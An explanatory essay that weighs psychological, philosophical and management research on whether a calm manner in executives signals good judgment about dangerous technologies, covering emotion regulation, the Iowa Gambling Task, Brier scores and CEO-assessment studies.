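# Does Visible Emotional Composure Predict Sound Judgment in High-Stakes Technology Decisions?

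## What is being claimed when a calm manner is taken as a sign of good judgment?

Composure is the absence of visible agitation in a person's face, voice, posture and speech, whatever the person feels. Boards, investors, regulators and voters sometimes have to choose whom to trust with a technology that could do great harm, and they often count composure in a person's favor. They do so in the belief that people who look calm under pressure also have sound judgment, meaning that such people weigh evidence, probabilities and consequences well, given what they could know at the time.

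Take an assessor who interviews two executives for the top post at a company whose product could kill people if it failed. She asks both what they would do if a test, a week before launch, suggested that the shutdown mechanism might not work. One executive answers in an even voice and sits still. The other flushes, starts the same sentence twice, and says with some heat that the launch would have to stop. The assessor trusts the calm one. If manner alone moved her, her conclusion rests on a chain of four links:

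1. The executive looks calm.
2. So the executive feels calm, or has the emotion under control.
3. So the executive decides well.
4. So the executive will decide well on behalf of other people.

The inference from a calm manner to good judgment can fail at its first step, because assessors can misjudge whether someone is calm. An interview gives them only a small sample of behaviour, with no emergency under way. They also judge stillness against the faces they are used to. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* compared 45,231 facial reactions to evocative videos and found that many facial movements differed in intensity between Japan and Western countries, although they expressed similar experiences.

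Psychologists dispute the inference from looking calm to feeling calm. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled studies of six emotions, including fear and anger, to test whether each occurs with its predicted facial expression. For complete expressions, the average effect was only .13. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) replied that the same analyses show a substantial link, as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. But an assessor can rule out fear from a calm face only if fear nearly always shows, which neither side has established. An effect can be large by the standards of social psychology even if many frightened people look calm. "Under control" is also ambiguous, since a person may control an emotion's effect on the face without controlling its effect on the decision.

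Calm people can still decide badly, because being calm doesn't give them the facts they need. A calm executive may not understand a system's shutdown mechanism, or may feel so little concern about a failed test that they don't look at it again.

Deciding well for others, which can be called stewardship, also requires caring about their interests. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason discovers facts and the connections between causes and effects, but cannot by itself move anyone to act. He concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's own finger. Even if Hume's theory of motivation is wrong, an executive may estimate every probability correctly and choose effective means, but do so for the sake of the share price.

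If each of the four links held 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold together about 41 percent of the time. The calm executive could still be a good choice, but the assessor would have learned less from the calm than she thought.

### Five causes of the same calm

Much depends on why the person looks calm, and at least five different causes can produce the same surface.

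One source of a calm manner is skilled regulation of emotion. The executive feels fear, then either changes it, for instance by thinking differently about the situation (which psychologists call reappraisal), or keeps it from determining the decision. Adam Smith reserved his highest praise for this case in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. In a part he added for the 1790 edition, he described a person who feels the full distress of a calamity but still governs his conduct.

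Practice can also make people calm, with less effort. Smith thought war was the great school of composure, because soldiers learn from experience that many dangers are smaller than they look and that presence of mind often opens a way out. But people get used to the particular thing they have practised. An executive who has given two hundred interviews will be calm in an interview, but that is little evidence of how they would react in a control room at three in the morning.

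Some people react little by temperament, which Smith did not count as self-command. He thought that such "insensibility" took away much of the merit of a firm manner. He also warned that whoever feels little for his own misfortunes must feel less for those of other people. This warning is relevant to stewardship, but he offered no evidence beyond his own observation, so it is best read as a hypothesis.

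People also stay calm when they don't know about a danger. Hume listed "security", in the old sense of freedom from worry, among the passions that are unreasonable when they rest on a belief in something that does not exist. An executive who is at ease because she believes in a backup system that nobody installed is secure in this sense. Hume also thought that such passions give way as soon as the person sees the mistake, which suggests that an assessor could tell the executive the backup is missing and watch how her manner changes.

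The last cause of a calm manner is acting, in which the person still feels the emotion but hides its outward signs. Experimenters have tried to measure how much this harms the decision. Smith observed that people can hide a settled plan of revenge behind tranquillity and good humour, and that serious historians had admired them for it. His examples include Davila's praise of Catherine de' Medici's dissimulation.

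Calmness counts in an executive's favor if it comes from regulating emotion or from relevant practice, and against the executive if it comes from ignorance. A placid temperament could count either for or against, and a good performance of calm is mainly evidence of skill at performing. Several of these causes can also be present in one person, so an assessor who asks only whether someone is calm groups together cases that should raise her confidence in the person's judgment and cases that should lower it.

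### The case for trusting calm

Smith made a good argument for this belief. He thought strong feeling interferes with thinking even in people who master it. Someone with very lively feelings may behave perfectly well by a great effort, but the struggle disturbs the mind, and "in this disorder the judgment cannot always maintain its ordinary acuteness and precision." Such a person means to act properly but acts rashly. Smith advised such people to avoid soldiering and political faction as far as duty allowed. On this view, the flushed executive is giving herself attention that she should be giving to the shutdown mechanism.

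Smith also said that a calm temper gives "ease and security" to everyone around it. This seems to apply to organisations too, since an engineer with bad news has less to fear from a manager who doesn't lose their temper. And people who have handled real emergencies are likely to be calmer in the next one, so composure may be a sign of experience that the assessor can't observe directly. For composure to be evidence of good judgment, it only has to be more common among good deciders than among poor ones. Statisticians express how much more common it is as a likelihood ratio.

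Smith praised composure, but he also wrote that people can command their fear and anger from bad motives. He thought their self-command was still impressive, but extremely dangerous, because great courage can serve great injustice. He also noticed that spectators admire composure before they ask what it is for. Even people who approve of hanging a highwayman feel some regard for him if he faces it firmly.

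Hume thought that reason produces no noticeable emotion, and that people mistake some desires for reason because these also "cause no disorder in the soul". His examples of such calm passions include resentment as well as benevolence and the love of life. He was writing mostly about how people misread their own minds, and an onlooker has even less evidence. Yet Hume also gave some support to the belief that a calm manner is a sign of good judgment. He defined strength of mind as the prevalence of calm passions over violent ones, and regarded it as a virtue, though one that nobody possesses constantly.

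Modern employers have turned admiration for calm into a criterion for promotion called "executive presence", which roughly means seeming to belong in a senior job. The most detailed figures come from a 2012 survey of 268 senior executives, summarised in the Center for Talent Innovation's *Pillars of Executive Presence*. Two-thirds of them named gravitas as the core of presence. Of the behaviours that make up gravitas, they most often chose "exuding confidence and 'grace under fire'", which 79 percent said contributes to a woman's presence and 76 percent to a man's. The figures for integrity and "speaking truth to power" were 64 percent for women and 63 percent for men. Senior executives also said that presence accounts for 26 percent of what it takes to win the next promotion.

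These numbers measure what executives say they reward, not whether people with presence make better decisions. Because the survey item combines confidence with composure, nobody can tell how many respondents were choosing composure alone. In *The New Rules of Executive Presence*, Hewlett (2024) compared the 2012 results with a 2022 survey that had only 73 respondents. Confidence and decisiveness still led the gravitas traits, while inclusiveness and listening had risen. Hewlett reassures readers that presence can be learned, and says they must "act, speak, and appear" in ways that mark them out as leaders. But if people can learn a manner separately from judgment, that manner is weaker evidence of judgment for an assessor.

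Business schools still teach composure as an ideal. MIT Sloan Executive Education's *Building Executive Presence in Today's Workplace* lists staying composed when the stakes are high among the marks of gravitas. Within the management literature, however, *When Executive Presence Backfires* (Barnard-Bahn, 2026) warns that senior leaders who project too much confidence can narrow the information that reaches them.

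### How to score judgment

To test whether a calm manner is a sign of good judgment, researchers need a measure of judgment that doesn't depend on manner. Results are an unreliable measure, because both good and bad decisions can turn out either way. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, showed that people find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result. They described a 55-year-old man whose heart condition had forced him to stop work. Bypass surgery would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead, with the same information in the version where the operation succeeds as in the one where the patient dies. Twenty students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), and gave it 0.85 on average when the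 operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Among the 44 participants who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was smaller but remained, with averages of 1.71 and 0.96.

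A fairer evaluation looks at the process: what the decider knew, which options she considered, how likely she thought each result was, and how much weight she gave to the harm. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can count when the evaluator has little other information, especially when deciders have a motive to deceive the evaluator about what they knew. That exception covers many dealings between technology companies and the people who oversee them. In those cases, a disaster is a good reason to open an inquiry, but it can't replace the inquiry's findings.

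A single good result is even weaker evidence of good judgment when disasters are rare. Suppose each major decision by a careful executive has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, and each one by a careless executive has a 5 percent chance. Over ten independent decisions, the careful executive has about a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, and the careless one still has about a 60 percent chance.

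Forecasts give assessors more evidence, because people make many of them. Assessors should look for calibration, the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent of them happen. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) tabulated 85 forecasts of rain and found that it rained about half the time when the forecaster put the chance at 80 percent or more.

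Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, also proposed the score now named after him. In its common modern form, the score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Brier's own version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2. Suppose two executives each forecast that a safety test will pass and that a supplier will deliver on time. The test passes, but the supplier is late.

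| Stated probability, both times | Penalty for the test | Penalty for the supplier | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 70% | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 | 0.29 |

The more confident executive scores worse because the penalty for being confidently wrong outweighs the reward for being confidently right. But someone who forecast 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, better than either executive, which suggests that two forecasts can establish very little.

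Over a long series, forecasters score best by stating probabilities honestly, and a confident delivery does not improve their score. If an event's true probability is *p* and the forecaster states *f*, the expected penalty is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster controls only the squared term, which is zero when *f* = *p*. If the true probability is 70 percent, a forecaster who says so expects a penalty of 0.21, one who says 90 percent expects 0.25, and one who claims certainty expects 0.30.

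The Brier score also depends on how well a forecaster distinguishes occasions when an event is more likely from those when it is less likely, which calibration alone does not measure. In Brier's example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30 percent every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Those forecasts would have scored 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale, while the actual forecasts scored a better 0.19.

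Judgment about catastrophes is hard to assess because no executive faces enough of them to score. Assessors can instead score forecasts of ordinary outcomes, such as delivery dates, test results and numbers of incidents. They then have to assume that someone who is well calibrated about those is also well calibrated about the rare event that matters most, and one person's career is too short to test that assumption.

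## Do people decide better when they feel or show less emotion?

If emotion usually made decisions worse, a calm manner would be a fair sign of good judgment, at least when the calm was genuine. Some psychologists have tested this by comparing people who feel more emotion with people who feel less, regardless of how much they show. Others have asked people to hide or change an emotion and measured how the effort affected their thinking.

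### A calm patient who could not decide

The best-known argument that good decisions need emotion began with a patient whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio called Elliot. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio described a man in his thirties who had been a good husband and father and a model for his colleagues at a business firm before he developed a brain tumor the size of a small orange. Surgeons removed the tumor and the frontal lobe tissue it had damaged. Elliot lost much of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region on the underside and inner surface of the frontal lobes.

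He was still intelligent, but his decisions went badly wrong. At work he might stop sorting a client's documents and spend all day reading one of them, or spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort them by date or by size. He lost his job. Friends warned him about a disreputable business partner, but he invested all his savings with the man and went bankrupt. He divorced, remarried briefly and divorced again.

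Damasio's team looked for an intellectual fault in Elliot and could not find one. His IQ was in the superior range. He easily passed a card-sorting test that most patients with frontal lobe damage fail, in which the rule changes without warning. He did at least as well as healthy people when asked to suggest ways out of awkward social situations, imagine what might follow when a bank teller hands over too much money, and reason about moral dilemmas. At the end of one session, after listing many workable options, he smiled and added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

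Damasio had noticed Elliot's "respectful, diplomatic composure" at their first meeting and thought little of it. Over many hours of conversation, he never saw Elliot sad, impatient or annoyed, even when Elliot was asked the same questions repeatedly. He came to believe that Elliot "simply did not have any turmoil to hush" and so was not restraining himself. Elliot eventually confirmed this after looking at pictures of burning houses and injured people, saying that subjects that had once moved him no longer did.

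If an assessor asked Elliot what he would do about a faulty shutdown mechanism, he would probably give several sensible options in an even voice. Damasio pointed out that most of his own tests had the same weakness as this question, because they asked for options and likely consequences without making Elliot choose, and his answers did not change the situation he faced next.

Elliot's case shows that a calm, intelligent person can make terrible decisions. It is much weaker evidence that he decided badly because he felt so little. The damage also destroyed the white matter at the core of his right frontal lobe, which may have directly impaired his ability to plan. Very few calm executives resemble him. Most have feelings that they either keep to themselves or have learned to manage.

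### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio explained cases like Elliot's with the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"). When a choice turns out well or badly, the body reacts, for example with sweating or a faster heartbeat, and the brain links the reaction to that kind of choice. When the person later considers a similar choice, the bodily reaction returns, or the brain reproduces something like it, and this marks the option as promising or dangerous. The person can then ignore most of the bad options and compare the few that remain. Damasio thought people notice only some of these markers, as gut feelings. On this theory, Elliot could list his options, but none felt better or worse than the others.

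To test the hypothesis, Damasio and his colleagues at the University of Iowa designed a card game, now called the Iowa Gambling Task. The player draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins some play money, but some cards also carry a penalty. The first ten cards of each deck work out as follows.

| Deck | Prize on every card | Penalties | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
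| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

To do well, players have to give up the bigger prizes. In a 1997 experiment, the Iowa team measured small changes in how much players' skin sweated. They also stopped the game after 20 cards, and again after every ten, to ask what players knew and felt about it. Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D. They also began to sweat more before drawing from a bad deck, apparently before they could say which decks were bad. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex kept drawing from the bad decks. According to *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, their skin reacted to wins and losses, but they never developed the warning reaction that healthy players had before choosing.

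Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players knew more than they could show by answering two vague questions. They asked 20 students the original questions during the game and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire, which asked them to rate each deck, estimate its average result and name the deck they would pick if they could use only one. At every interruption, including the one after card 20, most of the students with the questionnaire could identify one of the two decks that had paid them best so far. They identified good decks more reliably than they chose them, and nearly all who chose well could give estimates that justified the choice. The students may therefore have been using conscious knowledge, and if so, the experiment is not evidence that hidden bodily signals guided them first.

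Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and had not measured skin conductance. Other experimenters later measured skin conductance and also questioned players in detail. Most players knew enough to choose well after about 40 cards, and before then the experimenters found no difference in sweating that could have signaled which deck to avoid. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) rejects the theory more fundamentally, arguing that bodily responses play no important part in producing emotions. Defenders of the hypothesis answer that its critics have misread it. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* notes that many objections assume somatic markers must be unconscious or must replace reasoning.

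The critics seem to have the stronger argument about unconscious guidance. But Elliot consciously knew his options and their consequences, and still could not settle on one. Maia and McClelland's students also knew which deck was best more often than they picked it, so something other than knowledge must have affected their choices, even if it was only curiosity about the other decks. This is compatible with Hume's view that reason alone cannot move anyone to act.

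The card game also gives a reason not to trust gut feelings too much. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, counted how often the students had drawn from each deck. Students who answered the original questions took only about 14 of their 100 cards from deck A, but 27 from deck B, almost as many as from the good deck D. Decks A and B lose the same amount over ten cards, but deck B wins on nine of them and loses more than those winnings on the other. Students who filled in the detailed questionnaire drew about 22 cards from deck B, although the difference between the two groups was small enough to be chance.

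As far as anyone knows, these students had healthy brains and ordinary emotions, yet many of them still liked the deck that gave a gain on nearly every draw and one ruinous loss. A technology that works well for years and then fails catastrophically has a similar pattern of gains and losses. If experience shapes feelings, they are likely to be least useful for this kind of danger, because most people who run the technology will never have experienced such a failure.

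### Investors with strong feelings

Healthy people also differ in how strongly they feel. Seo and Barrett (2007), in *Being Emotional During Decision Making—Good or Bad?*, asked whether those who feel more make worse investments. They recruited members of six investment clubs in the northeastern United States and analysed the results of 101 of them, whose average age was about 25. Each member got $10,000 of play money to invest in 12 real stocks, with the names removed, over 20 business days. The researchers paid them between $100 and $1,000 in real money, depending on how well they invested.

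Once a day, the investors logged on to a website, read the latest prices, saw how they were doing, rated their feelings and then traded. They rated 22 adjectives, such as "excited", "afraid" and "calm", from 0 to 4. To measure the intensity of an investor's feelings each day, Seo and Barrett averaged nine pleasant ratings if pleasant feelings were stronger, or nine unpleasant ratings if unpleasant feelings were. They then averaged each investor's daily scores.

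To measure how much each investor's feelings affected the decisions, they also calculated how far the riskiness of the person's portfolio rose or fell with their mood. Someone who bought volatile stocks when cheerful and someone who bought them when miserable both counted as swayed by emotion. An investor who took about the same risks in any mood counted as good at regulating emotion's influence.

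Investors with more intense feelings earned higher returns relative to the average of the 12 stocks (correlation 0.23), as did investors who kept their feelings from swaying their risk taking (0.27). Both relationships are modest. Squaring the correlations shows that returns share about 5 percent of their variation with emotional intensity and about 7 percent with this kind of emotional regulation.

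How strongly investors felt was almost unrelated to how much they let their feelings influence their trades (the correlation was 0.02). So even an observer who could read an investor's emotions perfectly would have learned very little about whether those emotions were driving the trades. Seo and Barrett also found no evidence for their prediction that strong feelings would help most when investors could control the influence of those feelings.

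Seo and Barrett describe the successful investors as people with "hot heads", but their measure doesn't fully support this, because "calm" and "relaxed" were among its nine pleasant words. Suppose one investor rates "calm", "relaxed" and "satisfied" at 4, "happy" and "interested" at 3, and everything else at 0. Her pleasant ratings average 2. Another rates "afraid", "angry" and "nervous" at 4, "irritated" and "frustrated" at 3, and everything else at 0. His unpleasant ratings also average 2. Both would count as having stronger feelings than the average participant, who scored 1.41, even though the first investor is mostly calm and content.

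The direction of cause is also uncertain, as Seo and Barrett acknowledge. The investors saw their results and their expected pay just before they rated their feelings, so being several hundred dollars ahead could have caused strong feelings. Bold investors may also have been lucky, because the market for these stocks rose on 14 of the 20 days and the researchers did not adjust returns for the riskiness of each portfolio. And because the investors reported their feelings privately on a website, nobody knows which of them looked composed.

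Seo and Barrett advise managers to pay close attention to their feelings and name them precisely. They found that investors who distinguished between being sad, angry and nervous, instead of just feeling bad, were less swayed by their moods. But those investors did not earn more. The direct correlation between this skill and returns was −0.14, which could easily be chance. The advice may still be good, but it assumes that naming feelings precisely makes moods less influential and that this in turn improves returns, and the evidence for both steps is weak.

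In some other investment games, emotion costs people money. *Do emotions benefit investment decisions?* (Hinvest, Alsharman and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2005 experiment in which people had 20 chances to bet a dollar on a coin toss. They would either lose the dollar or win $2.50, so the best policy was to bet every time. Healthy people bet 58 percent of the time, while patients with the same kind of brain damage as Elliot bet 79 percent of the time. The healthy players' feelings apparently made them too cautious. The patients' indifference to loss, which is harmful when the decks are bad, helped them here because the gamble was good.

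Hinvest and colleagues ran a study with 30 students and staff at the University of Bath, who divided imaginary money between a share and a bank account. They measured sweating just before each decision. When the share fell and then recovered, people who sweated more earned less. When it rose and then fell, people who sweated more earned very slightly more, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. With two other price patterns, sweating and earnings were unrelated. Hinvest and colleagues conclude that emotion helps or hurts depending on the situation. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because only one of the four patterns gave a clear result and only eight participants had ever traded.

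### Stress, fear and anger

Experiments on acute stress come closer to an emergency than a month of trading with imaginary money does. Experimenters put people under stress, for example by having them hold a hand in ice-cold water, and then test their thinking. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), a meta-analysis of such experiments, found that stress impairs working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it. It also impairs cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch from one rule or idea to another. An engineer needs both to keep several instrument readings in mind and to drop a theory when a new reading contradicts it. These findings are the best experimental support for Adam Smith's belief that strong feeling impairs the judgment even of people who mean to act well.

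The effect of stress on risk-taking is less clear. The review researchers still cite most, a 2016 meta-analysis by Starcke and Brand, pooled 32 experiments and concluded that people make riskier choices under stress. The effect was small, and newer experiments have not settled the question. In *Acute stress differentially influences risky decision-making processes by sex*, Gray, Malone and Shields (2025) randomly assigned 147 people to a stressful procedure or a control condition. Most people mind losing $100 more than they enjoy winning $100. Stress narrowed that difference, according to the University of Arkansas' *People Make Riskier Choices When Stressed, and Here's Why*, and it affected men's decisions more than women's. But in *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, a brain-imaging experiment, people who had just been through a stressful procedure were more likely to choose a guaranteed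 win over a gamble.

*Risky decision-making in the balloon analogue risk task* (Fricke, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tested whether raising stress hormones changes how much risk people take. The researchers gave 96 healthy adults a pill that raises cortisol, one that raises noradrenaline, both, or a placebo. Before and after taking the pills, participants played a game in which each click inflates a virtual balloon and earns a cent, but a burst balloon pays nothing. The drugs had the expected physical effects but did not substantially change how far people inflated the balloons.

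The participants in this experiment could not tell the drugs from the placebo, and their moods stayed the same. They had some of the physical signs of stress without feeling stressed. The feeling of stress, or whatever causes it, may be what changes people's choices. Fricke and colleagues are more cautious and mention other possible explanations, including the dose and timing of the drugs.

Part of the disagreement may arise because stress makes people choose more at random, which would make them look bold in a game where most players are cautious and timid in a game where most players are bold. Stress may also affect people differently. *How virtual urban green spaces influence stress and risk-taking* lists one study in which stress increased risk taking only in people with social anxiety, and others in which it did so only in men.

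*Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* reports that, among people who went through a stressful procedure, those whose cortisol rose least made riskier decisions. This is only a correlation, and cortisol is not visible in someone's face. But if people who react less to stress were generally more careful, one would expect the opposite result.

Stress does not seem to make people impatient, another fault that calm leaders supposedly avoid. Someone who prefers €20 today to €40 in a month is discounting the future heavily, and several early studies reported that stressed people do this more. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, pooled 11 studies and found no effect. Some experimenters have even found that acute stress improves scores on decision-making tests. Riskier choices are also not always worse, as the coin-toss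 gamble shows.

The results are clearer when researchers study emotions separately. Frightened people tend to take fewer risks and to think that bad outcomes are more likely. Across 68 samples with more than 9,500 participants, the average correlation between fear and these tendencies is about 0.22, though it varies a great deal from study to study. In 2001, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that angry people made optimistic estimates of risk and preferred riskier options, while fearful people did the reverse. Their explanation was that frightened people tend to see a situation as uncertain and out of their control, while angry people tend to feel sure about what happened and able to do something about it.

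This complicates the case of the executive who flushed when the assessor asked about the shutdown mechanism. If she was afraid, she may have overestimated the chance that the mechanism would fail, but if she was angry, perhaps at whoever skipped an earlier test, she may have underestimated it. An assessor who notes only that she was agitated can't tell which way to correct her estimate.

A person who feels neither emotion does not necessarily judge more accurately either. A frightened engineer may estimate a danger more accurately than colleagues who have all grown used to it, but if the company has already tested the mechanism 50 times, the same fear may only delay a useful product.

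### Hiding an emotion and changing it

All of this concerns what people feel, but assessors see only what people show. Psychologists distinguish suppression, which is hiding an emotion one still feels, from reappraisal, which is thinking about a situation differently so that one feels the emotion less. A surgeon who is horrified by a wound but keeps a straight face is suppressing, while one who feels less horror because they look at the wound as a technical problem is reappraising.

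Jane Richards and James Gross compared hiding emotion with trying to feel less of it in experiments published in 2000. In one, they showed people slides of injured men and gave them some information about each man. They told one group to hide any reaction, another to view the slides with the detached interest of a medical professional, and a third just to watch. The people who hid their reactions later remembered less of the information than those who just watched, while the detached group's memory for it did not suffer.

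Richards and Gross also found that people who suppressed their reactions to a film remembered its details less well. They found poorer memories among people who habitually suppress emotion in daily life, but not among people who habitually reappraise. This is probably because suppression takes continuous effort. The emotion keeps coming back, so people have to keep checking and correcting their faces, which leaves less attention for what others are saying. Reappraisal happens earlier, and once someone sees the situation differently, they have less emotion to hide.

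Two directors might keep the same blank expression while an engineer explains that a safety test failed. One is frightened and is concentrating on hiding it. The other was briefly frightened, reminded herself that the test exists to catch such failures, and is now listening. If the laboratory results carry over to boardrooms, the first director will miss more of what the engineer says than the second, and nobody else in the room will know. He would perhaps do better to let his worry show.

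These experiments are limited evidence about decisions, because Richards and Gross measured memory. Someone can forget a few details and still decide well, especially if the engineer's report is in front of them. The participants also hid emotion because an experimenter told them to, and people who have done it for 30 years in difficult meetings may find it less tiring. Still, the experiments make it doubtful that keeping a straight face takes no mental effort, and an organisation that punishes visible worry may be reducing its staff's attention.

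Reappraisal also has a danger that experiments with slides are unlikely to reveal. The people who looked at the injured men could do nothing for them, so they lost nothing by feeling less. A director can act on a failed safety test, but she may not if reappraisal has made her less afraid. She will feel calmer if she tells herself that a faulty sensor probably caused the result, and also if she has read the data and found that the sensor was faulty. Both are reappraisal in the psychologists' sense, and neither takes much attention, but she has good reason to be calm only in the second case.

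Seo and Barrett's study of investors suggests another way a composed person can decide badly. The investors did better when they kept their feelings from changing how much risk they took, and suppressing emotion doesn't guarantee that. A director can keep her voice level throughout a meeting and then vote to launch because she is furious with the colleague who wants to delay.

People who regulate emotion well in calm conditions may also lose some of that ability under stress. Reappraisal takes mental effort and probably draws on the working memory and flexibility that stress impairs. Studies of stress hormones have had mixed results, with some people regulating their emotions better under stress and others worse.

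## Do people rated as calm under pressure turn out to be better leaders?

Experiments on stress and suppression usually end within hours, and few of the participants have run a company. A board choosing a chief executive wants to know how someone will perform over several years. The most direct evidence comes from private equity, where investors sometimes pay specialists to assess the person who will run a company they are about to buy or fund.

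### Grades for 316 candidates

In *Which CEO Characteristics and Abilities Matter?*, Kaplan, Klebanov and Sorensen (2012) used the consulting firm ghSMART's assessments of 316 candidates for chief executive, made between 2000 and 2006. About half were candidates for jobs in buyouts, where investors take over a company that is usually well established. The rest were candidates at younger companies backed by venture capital. In a four-hour interview, an assessor asked each candidate about their childhood, education and every job, and for specific examples of what they had done. The assessor then graded 30 characteristics, including "Calm", from D to A+.

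ghSMART's guidelines defined calm as "stable performance when under heavy pressure or stress". Candidates got a low grade if they overreacted to high-pressure situations and failed to reach their goals. The assessors were therefore grading what candidates had done, as the candidates themselves described it, and not how they looked. A manager whose hands shook all through a factory fire, but who got everyone out, should have received an A. Because the definition includes performance, it should also have made a link with later success easier to find.

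Investors hired or kept 224 of the candidates. Kaplan and colleagues measured their success in three ways. The narrowest was the investors' own verdict on 81 chief executives: 37 successes, 30 failures and 14 mixed results. The second added public information, such as whether the company had gone bankrupt or made a profitable sale. The broadest also counted favorable press and new funding. The researchers put the grades on a four-point scale, from 1 for B or below to 4 for A or A+, and estimated how the chance of success changed with each point.

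The table compares calm with "Commitments", which ghSMART defined as living up to agreements regardless of personal cost.

| Trait and measure of success | Buyouts | Venture-backed companies |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, investors' verdict | +0.085 (p = 0.39) | −0.074 (p = 0.20) |
| Calm, with public information | +0.028 (p = 0.68) | −0.056 (p = 0.28) |
| Calm, broadest measure | +0.039 (p = 0.42) | −0.028 (p = 0.44) |
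| Commitments, investors' verdict | +0.378 (p = 0.002) | −0.046 (p = 0.41) |
| Commitments, with public information | +0.310 (p < 0.001) | −0.108 (p = 0.047) |
| Commitments, broadest measure | +0.123 (p = 0.02) | −0.086 (p = 0.018) |

When investors judged success, each extra point on the calm rating was associated with an 8.5 percentage point higher chance of success in buyouts and a 7.4 percentage point lower chance in venture-backed companies. The p-value of 0.39 means that if calm made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 39 percent of the time. None of the six results for calm is statistically distinguishable from zero.

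These results don't rule out an effect of calm. The first figure rests on only 32 chief executives. Calculated from the p-value, the plausible range for the true effect in buyouts runs from 11 percentage points lower to 28 points higher for each point on the scale. The study could easily have missed a benefit of 15 points, which would matter to any investor. The largest group, 118 chief executives of venture-backed companies, gives a narrower range, from about 10 points lower to 4 points higher. But that result uses the crudest measure of success, and in those companies even the assessors' ratings of general ability did not predict success.

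Calm may also have shown no effect because nearly everyone got a good grade for it. The average was 3.19 out of 4, and the scale combines A with A+, so it can't separate the calmest people from others with top grades. But grades for commitments and persistence were higher on average and varied less, and both traits strongly predicted success in buyouts. Bunched grades probably made an effect of calm harder to detect, but they can't fully explain why none appeared.

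The result for commitments also needs caution, because with 30 traits to test, one or two would normally pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance, although a p-value of 0.002 is harder to dismiss. The relationship was negative in venture-backed companies, and significantly so on two of the three measures. Kaplan and colleagues speculate that the head of a small company has many jobs and can't get stuck on one. The trait is also ambiguous. ghSMART's guidelines describe a high scorer as someone who "gets the job done, no matter what." At a company with a faulty shutdown mechanism, that could describe an executive who keeps a promise to the regulator or one who sticks to the launch date.

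All of these figures are about commercial success. An executive who stops a launch because of a failed test may cost investors money and so could count as a failure. The researchers also found no clear link between success and integrity, yet integrity still matters in someone who controls a dangerous technology. So the data do not support trusting calm executives, but they are also weak evidence against it.

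### Emotional stability

Psychologists have much more data on a related trait called emotional stability, one of the "Big Five" broad dimensions that many of them use to describe personality. They usually measure it with questionnaires about how easily people become anxious, upset or moody. The scores reflect the emotions people report feeling, so someone who worries constantly but hides it well would score low.

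In 2002, the psychologist Timothy Judge and three colleagues pooled the available studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between emotional stability and leadership, after correcting for imperfect measurement. The correlation was about the same for leader emergence, which is whether other people see someone as a leader (0.24), and leader effectiveness, which is how well the person leads (0.22).

This supports the belief that calm people make better leaders, though the effect is modest. If emotional stability and effectiveness both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.22, about 57 of every 100 leaders with above-average stability would be above average in effectiveness, compared with about 43 of every 100 leaders with below-average stability. An assessor who sees only a calm face would predict effectiveness less accurately, because the face is an imperfect guide to emotional stability.

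The effectiveness scores also came mostly from people who worked with the leader, such as bosses and subordinates. If those people think good leaders are calm, they may give calm leaders better ratings for the same decisions. And leading a successful team could make someone less anxious.

The link with job performance in general is weaker. Barrick, Mount and Judge (2001) combined earlier meta-analyses and found a correlation of about 0.13 between emotional stability and overall job performance. Pletzer and Abrahams (2025) reviewed the evidence again in *Personality and job performance* and concluded that the strongest predictor among personality traits is conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised, careful and reliable. An assessor with time to look into only one trait would do better to check an executive's conscientiousness, for example by finding out whether she reads the test reports,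 than to check how much she worries.

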